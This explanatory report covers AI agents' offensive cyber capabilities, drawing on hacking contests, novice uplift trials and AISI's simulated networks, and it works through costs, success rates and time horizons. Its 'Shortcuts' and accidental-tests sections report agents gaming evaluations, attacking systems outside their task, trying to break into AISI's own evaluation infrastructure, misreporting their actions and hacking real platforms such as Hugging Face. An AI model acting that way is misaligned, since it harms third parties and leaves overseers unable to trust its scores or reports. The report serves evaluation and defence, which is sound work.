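Below the leading teams, the AI teams were well ahead of the human ones. Hack The Box reports that AI teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of human teams overall, and at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5 percent of each group. In those top groups, the AI teams' median solving time was about a quarter of the human teams'. The AI teams' advantage was largest on medium-difficulty puzzles and smaller on hard ones.

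The figure of 3.2 includes the 517 human teams that tried a puzzle but solved none, more than half of the total. Among teams that solved at least one, the rates were 27 percent for AI teams and 16 percent for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7. Teams also chose their own category, and people who connect an agent to a contest are probably keener than the average entrant. The company concludes that combinations of humans and AI win, but no AI team competed without people, so the contest can't show what the people added.

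*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a contest in which agents worked alone, held in March 2025 by the authors' organisation, Palisade Research, and Hack The Box. The best agents came 20th and 21st of 403 registered teams, each solving 19 of the 20 puzzles. They were about as fast as the top human teams, some of which included professional contest players. A week later, in a harder contest with 8,129 registered teams, the best agent solved 20 of 62 puzzles and came 859th. The first contest used only puzzles that an agent could solve on its own computer, while about two-thirds of those in the second required it to interact with another machine. Palisade's own harness was not built for such interaction, and its agents solved at most five puzzles.

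An AI agent's ranking depends as much on the strength of the human field as on the agent. 유 (2026) reported in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that in July 2026 an AI entrant reached the finals of Codegate, a leading international hacking contest held in Seoul, and came 18th in the general division. That is only slightly better than the 20th place of March 2025, but finalists are much harder to beat than an open field.

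Agents in 2025 also tended to quickly solve what they could and then stall. Anthropic reports that in a contest for technology companies in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and climbed to fourth place out of about 180 teams. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

Comparing AI agents with human testers is becoming harder because many of the best human teams now use agents too. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 Hack The Box contest had at least one agent. Agents held 2.7 percent of the accounts and produced 4.6 percent of the points. Strong teams may adopt new tools sooner, so this doesn't show that agents put those teams at the top.

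Puzzles also differ from intrusions in ways that tend to help an agent. Every puzzle has a solution, and the contest system confirms at once when a player has found it. Wrong guesses usually carry little penalty, and no defender is watching. On a real network, an attacker must first decide which of thousands of machines to examine, and many of them will have no flaw the attacker can use.

Lin and colleagues' results show that agents with similar puzzle scores can perform very differently on a real network. On a standard set of puzzles called Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6 percent in ARTEMIS and 45.9 percent in CyAgent, a difference they attributed to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. The ability to plan and keep track of a long job mattered far more on the network than on the puzzles.

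### Whether AI makes novices capable

An agent that performs as well as a professional doesn't necessarily enable a beginner to do the same, because the beginner has to set it up, give it a sensible goal and notice when it has gone wrong. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a case study that followed one undergraduate through this process for almost a year. The undergraduate was also one of the paper's two authors.

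The student used CAI, an agentic framework from Alias Robotics, mostly with Anthropic's older Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7 models. After practising on beginner puzzles, the student tried five from a national contest in Austria and solved four. Schachner and Wachter compared this with a survey of 29 people who had attempted some of the same puzzles. The student was faster than the average respondent on two of the four and slower on the other two. One of the slower two took seven hours, against an average of 1.8, partly because CAI couldn't operate a debugging tool properly and the student had to do some of the work by hand. The student spent ten hours on the fifth puzzle and tried about 20 approaches without solving it.

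On most puzzles, the student tried more approaches than others had and spent less time on each. Schachner and Wachter suggest the tool helped mainly by giving an overview and a place to start. The student had found contests intimidating before, but afterwards felt able to solve beginner puzzles alone.

These results do not measure uplift, because nobody knows how the student would have done in a year of practice without CAI. The student also had about six years' experience of running computer systems, so "novice" here means new to hacking. Between 4 and 18 respondents answered for each puzzle. They reported their own times from memory, and many of them used AI in their work. The study is useful as an account of how a technically experienced beginner learns, but it cannot show whether AI makes novices dangerous.

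Aguirre and colleagues ran a large controlled trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 participants. Half had access to leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Each participant attempted tasks from three complete attack chains on prepared systems.

AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants finished a whole chain. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough knowledge or motivation to get started. Novices who completed a challenge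 did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this difference was also not statistically significant.

The 18-point gain among novices with AI wasn't statistically significant and could easily be chance, but it could also be real and important. If half of the participants were novices, each group of novices had about 39 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two such groups can be as large as 22 points in either direction. Refusals may also have lowered the effect. Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those people needed three or more follow-ups.

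These findings soon went out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same researchers reran the challenges with Claude Code, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it plain instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck. Human participants in the trial had eight hours and a chatbot, and almost all of them failed the harder challenges.

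This is a striking change in less than a year, but the rerun can't separate the effects of two differences. The newer models were stronger, and they could act through tools, whereas people in the trial had to carry out a chatbot's suggestions themselves. The rerun may also slightly overstate the agent's ability, because one model used progress that a different model had left behind on a target system. Sperisen and colleagues present this as a separate danger, since agents may be able to build on earlier break-ins that nobody has fully cleaned up.

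Researchers operated the agent in the rerun, so the conclusion about novices is an inference, though a fairly safe one for these challenges. If an agent needs only a plain request, the person making it contributes almost nothing beyond installing the program. In a real attack, the person must also choose a victim, avoid being caught and make use of what they steal. Sperisen and colleagues limit their claim to unpatched systems and note that AI may also be helping defenders.

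### A trial that would answer the question

Nobody appears to have published a large trial in which novices used agents as capable as those of 2026. Such a trial would need at least three randomly assigned groups: novices with ordinary security tools and a search engine, novices with a chatbot, and novices with an agent. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much of any improvement comes from the agent's ability to act. Researchers would also run the agent by itself many times, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Adding groups of professionals with and without the agent would show whether AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts or helps both equally.

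To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 10 to 30 percent, researchers need about 60 people in each group. For a rise from 10 to 20 percent, they need about 200 per group. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in various fields, and the median study had 110 participants in total. A trial of that size with three groups could miss an effect that policymakers would care about.

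The practitioners also described problems specific to AI. One, working on a cybersecurity study, found that a model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. A three-month trial can end up measuring several models under one name. Researchers therefore need the developer to keep the model and its safeguards unchanged until the last participant has finished.

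Keeping AI away from the control group is just as difficult, because anyone with a web browser can find a chatbot, whereas participants in a drug trial can't easily get the drug elsewhere. Paskov and colleagues list several remedies, including restricted laptops, monitoring, and a period after the study when participants can admit to cheating without penalty, so that researchers can exclude the results of those who cheated.

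Participants' experience with AI matters too. One practitioner expected that someone who had never used AI would show little uplift at first but might succeed after six months of learning. Researchers can measure this experience beforehand and balance it across the groups. They could also train some of the novices for several weeks, because a decision about releasing a model depends on both what beginners can do today and what they could do after practice.

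Participants will know whether they have an agent, and their expectations may affect how hard they try, but the people who score the results don't need to know. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a preregistered trial with 153 participants, kept its investigators unaware of who had AI. It found no significant difference in how many participants completed a laboratory workflow (5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group), even though models do well on written biology tests. Hacking may turn out differently, since an agent can do the computer work itself but can't do physical laboratory work.

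The tasks should be new to the model. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live contest in which researchers gave 41 participants an AI assistant and ran four autonomous agents on the same new puzzles. For a trial about attacks, whole networks with several possible routes to the goal would be better than puzzles. A negative result on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Researchers should record whether each person finished, how far they got, how long it took and what it cost.

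The target should also have defenders who can detect an intruder and respond. Sperisen and colleagues recommend this because agents now solve the undefended challenges too easily for scores to be very informative. Defenders would make the trial much more expensive, and the result would depend on their skill, so every group would have to face defenders of similar ability.

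## Two simulated networks: The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, has agents carry out whole simulated attacks without human help. Its results cover models released from August 2024 onwards, so they show how quickly agents improved at the same task. The first two networks it used were The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. A security company designed and built them, according to a note of thanks from AISI in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

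### What the agent faces

The Last Ones imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The agent starts inside the network, so the range doesn't test initial access. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the agent starts without any account names or passwords. The planned attack has 32 steps, grouped under nine milestones that run from initial reconnaissance to the takeover of the whole network. The score is the number of steps the agent completes.

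Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. It has only seven steps, but it was the harder of the two networks.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI ran The Last Ones. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens. The agent learns whether it has finished the whole task but gets no signal about partial progress, so after 20 correct steps it has no confirmation that it is on the right path. The harness is simple. When the conversation grows too long, the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier part.

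The budget counts everything the model reads and writes. The harness sends the conversation back to the model before each action, so the same text counts many times. If the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, 100 million tokens are enough for about 1,000 actions.

The ranges leave out most of what makes a real intrusion risky for the attacker. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, notes that they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alert. The chance of exposure, q, is therefore zero in the formula for cost per success that includes exposure, (c + qD)/p. The results can show whether an agent can get through a weak network, but not whether it could do so unnoticed.

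AISI's first paper on the ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones. The April evaluation raised the estimate to 20 hours. Neither figure is a time that testers actually took.

The steps also differ greatly in how long they take. In the first paper, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or about two-thirds, but AISI estimated that these made up only about six of the 14 hours of work, which is less than half. The other ten steps made up about eight hours, an average of 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for the first 22.

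### Longer runs and more attempts

The first paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps and never got past the third.

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. AISI later reported that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at the higher budget, which is consistent with that figure. Progress was roughly log-linear, with each tenfold increase in tokens adding about the same number of steps (about six for Opus 4.6). If that pattern had continued, Opus 4.6 would have needed several hundred times the 100-million-token budget to reach step 32 on average, and it took a better model to finish the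 attack.

AISI stresses that operators need no particular technical sophistication to benefit from a larger budget. They raise a limit in the settings, and the harness keeps the loop going while the model reviews its failures and chooses what to try next. Operators can get a 59 percent improvement by spending more money, whereas improving a human attacker's results that much would require training or replacing the attacker. The same benefit is available with open-weight models, which AISI found in July 2026 to be four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks.

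Paying for more attempts also takes no skill. If an agent completes an attack in 30 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). Each attempt on a range starts with a fresh copy of the network, which an attacker would not get when targeting a single real company.

More attempts can't always replace longer ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, reports that no model had completed The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as much as one run of 100 million, but on that evidence none of the ten would have completed the attack. An operator with a fixed budget therefore has to make each run long enough to have a chance of success before spending money on more runs.

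The best published guide to costs comes from narrower tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave models separate hacking problems with much larger token budgets than usual. Under AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the same price per token, a 100-million-token run would cost up to about $120. Newer models may cost more.

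Suppose an attempt at The Last Ones costs $500 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. The expected cost of a success, c/p, is $833. An expert paid $60 an hour, roughly what the average US penetration tester earns, would cost $1,200 for 20 hours, even if success were certain. The agent is cheaper under these assumptions, but the gap is small enough that the model's price still matters. The comparison also ignores supervision and the consequences of being caught.

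Irregular proposes using cost per success to set the token limit for each run. When the limit is very low, almost every run fails and each success is expensive. Raising the limit lowers the cost per success until most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or is pursuing a dead end, and then the cost rises again. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their harder tasks. An attacker who kept records could find the cheapest limit in the same way.

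### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7, became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18. It did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI points out that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT section, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

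AISI then received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, a figure first reported as two of ten.

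| Model | Token budget | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

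Ten attempts are enough to show that an agent can finish the attack, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it will. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent for three successes in ten attempts, and about 26 to 88 percent for six. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, because no earlier model had completed that network.

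Two versions of one model can differ this much, which is a problem for anyone who relies on published scores. A reader who knew only the name "Claude Mythos Preview" would not know whether the model could complete Cooling Tower. AISI remarks that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new release.

AISI's accounts differ on whether larger budgets would have helped the best models further. In both its April and May evaluations, AISI expected performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues looked at five runs for each of five models and found that three models were still improving at the limit. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seemed unable to go further, while the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score, though not the maximum. The paper's threshold for levelling off is strict enough to mean that none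 of the five Mythos Preview runs gained a step in the second half of the budget. Some had presumably finished by then, and for the rest, starting again would probably have been a better use of the tokens.

AISI has since moved on to harder ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the most difficult has stronger security and no planted route through it, whereas the designers of The Last Ones made sure there was one.

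### Time horizons

A score on The Last Ones measures performance on that simulated network only. To follow progress across many tasks, AISI estimates time horizons, using a method from METR, a research non-profit. AISI assigns each of a set of separate hacking problems the time a human expert would need to solve it. Models attempt all the problems, and a statistical curve relates their success rate to this time, called the task length. The 80 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80 percent success rate.

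For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the figure was 16 minutes. This is the expert's time, and the model's own time may be much shorter or longer.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long, and it has even odds on a two-hour task. Its odds are then two to one at one hour and four to one, or 80 percent, at 30 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon is therefore two hours, and its 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes.

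In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, with eight months as an upper bound. The length of tasks that models could complete half the time had risen from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

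Some of this change may be due to the method. The December estimate covered the slower years before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and it relied on experts' guesses about how long each task takes. For the newer estimate, AISI had timed people on more than a third of the tasks. But leaving out any one model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software engineering tasks imply 4.2 months. The acceleration is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

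Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could no longer measure how much better, because it estimates a model's time horizon from how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and its tasks had become too easy to show that fall. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

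AISI kept the limit at 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones, but this lowers the best models' scores most. The tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person needs for the same task, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. About 8 percent of AISI's narrow tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80 percent time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes 80 percent of the time, from about two hours to about 14.

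Progress also appears faster with the larger budget. For models released over the preceding year, AISI found a trend about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half months. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it exceeds the longest task AISI described in May, so it seems to extend the curve beyond the data.

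The doubling time depends on the budget, so no single figure is correct. The 4.7-month figure is for models given a small, fixed budget. Somebody with more money to spend would have seen faster progress over the same period, and a criminal deciding whether to use an agent would care more about that faster rate.

Time horizons are most useful for comparing one model with the next. They don't show how an agent compares with a human attacker. An agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do any two hours of an expert's work, because the tasks are self-contained problems, and agents fail at some things people do quickly while easily completing others that people find hard. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set. The measure also leaves out what the expert would cost and how often the expert would fail.

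### Shortcuts

All of these scores are based on the assumption that the agent solved the intended problem. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on July 21, 2026, examined how often models try to cheat instead. AISI counts an action as cheating when it falls outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal by an unintended route. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

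According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some of their runs without being prompted to. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, and AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability.

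In one test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure infrastructure.

AISI found such cases by having another language model read the record of each run and flag suspicious actions. It checked this monitor against examples that people had identified, and it treats the resulting rates as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. Asking the models was less reliable, since they didn't consistently report what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut. In some cases the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took it anyway.

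AISI's staff review the transcripts behind all its published capability results by hand, including those for The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and to the best of their knowledge no shortcut has inflated any of them. This depends on reviewers recognising shortcuts, but the possible error is limited for a model like GPT-5.4. Its success rate would have risen by at most 14 percentage points if every attempt the monitor flagged had succeeded and counted as a genuine solution. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also found agents using their tools to cheat, and AISI reports that shortcuts significantly affected METR's evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

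Some shortcuts say more about real attacks than others. A model that finds a puzzle's solution online has shown no skill that would help it attack a company, because nobody has published the solution to that company's network. Breaking into the evaluation software does take real hacking skill, even though the model used it on the wrong target. A criminal has no test rules to enforce and might even welcome that persistence.

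An agent that attacks systems its operator never chose could still cause trouble for the criminal, because it creates more chances of detection and may draw the attention of people who would otherwise have had no reason to investigate. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes agents acting outside the scope of a cyber-range task in 10 of 122 runs, partly because some tasks were misconfigured. Unusual traffic from one of those runs alerted AISI's security team.

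## Zero Energy: a hardened network with no planted route

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Unlike The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network, Zero Energy has strong security and no planted route to the goal. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research systems without human help in every run they completed.

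### The network and its defences

Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpecterOps, a security company, helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cybersecurity, reviewed the design. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network as "threat-modelled", meaning that the designers considered how an intruder might attack and chose defences to match.

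*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of these defences. The network has separately administered corporate, management and research parts, so an intruder who controls one does not automatically control the others. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, which keeps their passwords away from ordinary office computers. Machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, making it harder for an intruder to read or alter. Endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines, runs automatically, whereas The Last Ones had no defensive tools.

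The agent worked from a computer with the usual penetration-testing programs. It could reach the network but had no login for it. It also had no internet access, so it could not look anything up or download more tools. AISI gave it one objective, to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part, and no advice on how to do so.

When designers plant a route, they know the task can be solved, and they can divide the route into steps and count how many an agent completes. Zero Energy's designers planted no route, so they had no steps to count. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network was secure. Success is easier to interpret because it proves that a route existed, even though the designers had tried to leave none. It doesn't prove that the network was otherwise secure, and AISI later found that it had accidentally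 introduced at least one weakness.

### The results

AISI tested three models, which OpenAI released between July and November 2026.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three models, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

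The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much, but headlines favoured the fastest one. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that building a network is a different task from breaking into one.

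### What AISI means by original research

AISI reports that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services and designed experiments to test those hypotheses. They combined what they learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on network protocols, operating system internals, and cryptography.

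In much ordinary penetration testing, the tester identifies the software on a machine, recalls or looks up its known weaknesses, and tries them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this on the Equifax simulation when it recognised a 2017 flaw and wrote an exploit from memory. If no known weakness fits, the tester has to study how the system behaves, guess at something its designers overlooked, run a small experiment, and use the result to make a better guess. Most of the guesses will be wrong. The agent loop suits this work well because the model can read the result of every experiment and, with a command line, write whatever program the next one needs.

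An "original" technique can still depend on weaknesses that vendors have already fixed, so the models did not necessarily find zero-days. Zorz reports that the systems in the range had only the security updates available before September 2026, so they were more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Many real companies are at least that far behind. Originality is also a judgement by the people who studied the runs, not a measured score. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a capable model, fell far short of the same result, which suggests that AISI is describing a real change.

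### What 12 successes in 12 runs can show

The model's 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent, the lower limit of the exact two-sided 95 percent confidence interval. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹². The lower limit is the value of p at which that chance is 2.5 percent, and solving p¹² = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.735. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs, the lower limit is about 72 percent, or about 62 percent if the interrupted run counts as a failure.

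Luck can't plausibly explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose Sol had only three attempts. If the two models were equally good and three of the 15 runs were bound to fail, the chance that all three failures would be Sol's is 1 in 455. With more attempts, the chance would be even smaller.

These intervals describe further attempts on Zero Energy. A company assessing the risk to its own network needs to know what share of comparable networks the model could break into. For that question, AISI's sample is a single network, however many times the agents attacked it. The same calculation with one success in one trial gives a lower limit of 2.5 percent, and even that assumes Zero Energy was picked at random from among hardened networks. One success on each of ten different networks would raise the limit to 69 percent. Companies would learn far more from ten runs on ten networks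 than from 12 runs on one, but at five months per network, the preparation would take much longer.

### The price of a run

If GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always succeeds, its expected cost per success (c/p) is close to the average cost of a run. The median of $168 is a reasonable estimate of that average, although a few very long runs could make the average higher. Even if the true success rate were 74 percent, attempts at $168 each would come to about $230 per success.

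Both Astra models succeeded on every attempt, so success rates on Zero Energy can no longer be used to rank the best models. The improvement between the two was in median cost, which fell by 61 percent, and median time, which fell by 64 percent. Models solved the range the first time anyone used it, although Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

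Nobody appears to have reported a human attempt on Zero Energy, so the agent can't be compared directly with manual work. A rough comparison can start from The Last Ones, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. At a penetration tester's average pay, that would cost $1,200, seven times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder, though it can't say by how much, so an expert would probably need longer. Somebody capable of original research on hardened systems would probably also charge more. The agent is therefore very likely cheaper than an expert on this network, but the size of the gap is a guess.

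Conventional automation is the other baseline. A free scanner looks for weaknesses its developers already know about, and a network that specialists have reviewed should contain few of those. Nobody seems to have published a scanner's results on Zero Energy either, but a fixed program probably could not have done the experimental work that AISI describes.

The agents could also run at the same time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and some of the 12 runs must have overlapped, because with a median of 15.4 hours they would not fit into four days one after another. At the median price, an attacker could start runs against 12 networks at once for about $2,000, while a human expert can attack only one or two at a time.

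### A head start and no defenders

A mistake in the range's router settings let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's outer edge. They still had no logins, but AISI says they effectively began from assumed compromise, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether agents can gain initial access. In the next version, AISI plans to separately test agents starting outside the network and agents starting inside it.

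How much the mistake matters is debatable. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opening and still failed, so the opening alone was not enough. Real companies also misconfigure their routers, and an intruder who notices such an error will use it. But all 23 successes may have depended on this one accident, and another network might have no similar flaw, which is another reason to treat the 23 runs as evidence about a single network.

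The absence of defenders is the larger problem. The range's machines had automatic protection, but no security team watched for alarms, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted most of a day, and GPT-6 Astra's lasted nearly two days. An agent that works by experiment will also cause errors and odd behaviour that a defender might notice. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports the NCSC's view that such attacks would probably be detectable, and adds that detection helps only if defenders respond in time.

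If a security team stopped nine attempts out of ten, the success rate would fall to 10 percent and the model's cost per success would rise from $168 to $1,680. Before counting the risk of arrest, that is still cheap for a criminal with many possible victims. But a spy with a single target may not get a second attempt, because the company may close the route after the first.

Other omissions made the network easier to attack than a real one. AISI switched off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. Among other things, these protections shield login secrets from other programs on the same machine. Attackers often use stolen logins for lateral movement, so switching the protections off may have helped the agents considerably. The goal was also narrow, since the agents had to gain control of the research systems but did not have to keep it, take data out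 or cause damage.

The network's small size could have helped or hindered the agents. It had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in most organisations. A bigger network takes longer to explore, but it also offers more ways in, and real users can fall for deceptive messages. AISI notes that a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today.

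AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the refusals and filters that OpenAI applies in public use. That is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but it leaves open what an ordinary customer could do with it. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had tightened the safeguards for higher-risk requests before launch and that it vets people who want broader access. An attacker using the public version would have to get around those measures, and the Zero Energy results don't show how hard that would be.

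### A floor and a warning

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". According to Zorz, AISI thinks the models might do better with an improved harness, more money to spend or human guidance. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published the same day, tells organisations to reassess their risks but warns against treating the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

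The two statements are compatible, because AISI is describing how much more the models could achieve with extra help, and the NCSC how far the result applies to other networks. But the score is a floor only for the conditions tested. With the router fixed, the Windows protections on and a security team at work, the same models might do worse than 12 of 12, possibly much worse. There is also reason to be cautious about the word "hardened", since Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was much better defended than The Last Ones, but some systems are evidently better defended than Zero Energy.

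### Tests that reached real systems by accident

Some evidence about live networks comes from tests that went wrong. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents had joined that attack, apparently mostly to learn how their evaluation was scored. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was not involved. The agents that went outside the scope of AISI's range tasks also acted over the open internet, in what AISI called "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people", according to CyberScoop.

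These incidents show that agents can get into some live systems that nobody had prepared for them. In most cases they used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, which work on a real network just as they do in a simulation. The agents also tended to end up wherever something was open, and without a count of the systems they tried and failed to enter, their success rate is unknown. The incidents are good evidence of a danger to careless organisations, but offer little support for the idea that the experimental research seen on Zero Energy would work against a well-run company with defenders on duty. Martin adds that by late September nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches, but that was before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

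## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

Three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI had to decide how dangerous GPT-6 Astra was. It relied on its 2025 rules, its own tests, and tests by the security company Irregular. Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But nobody reported how human testers would do on the same tasks, so the results show how much Astra improved on Sol, but not how it compares with manual work.

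### High and Critical

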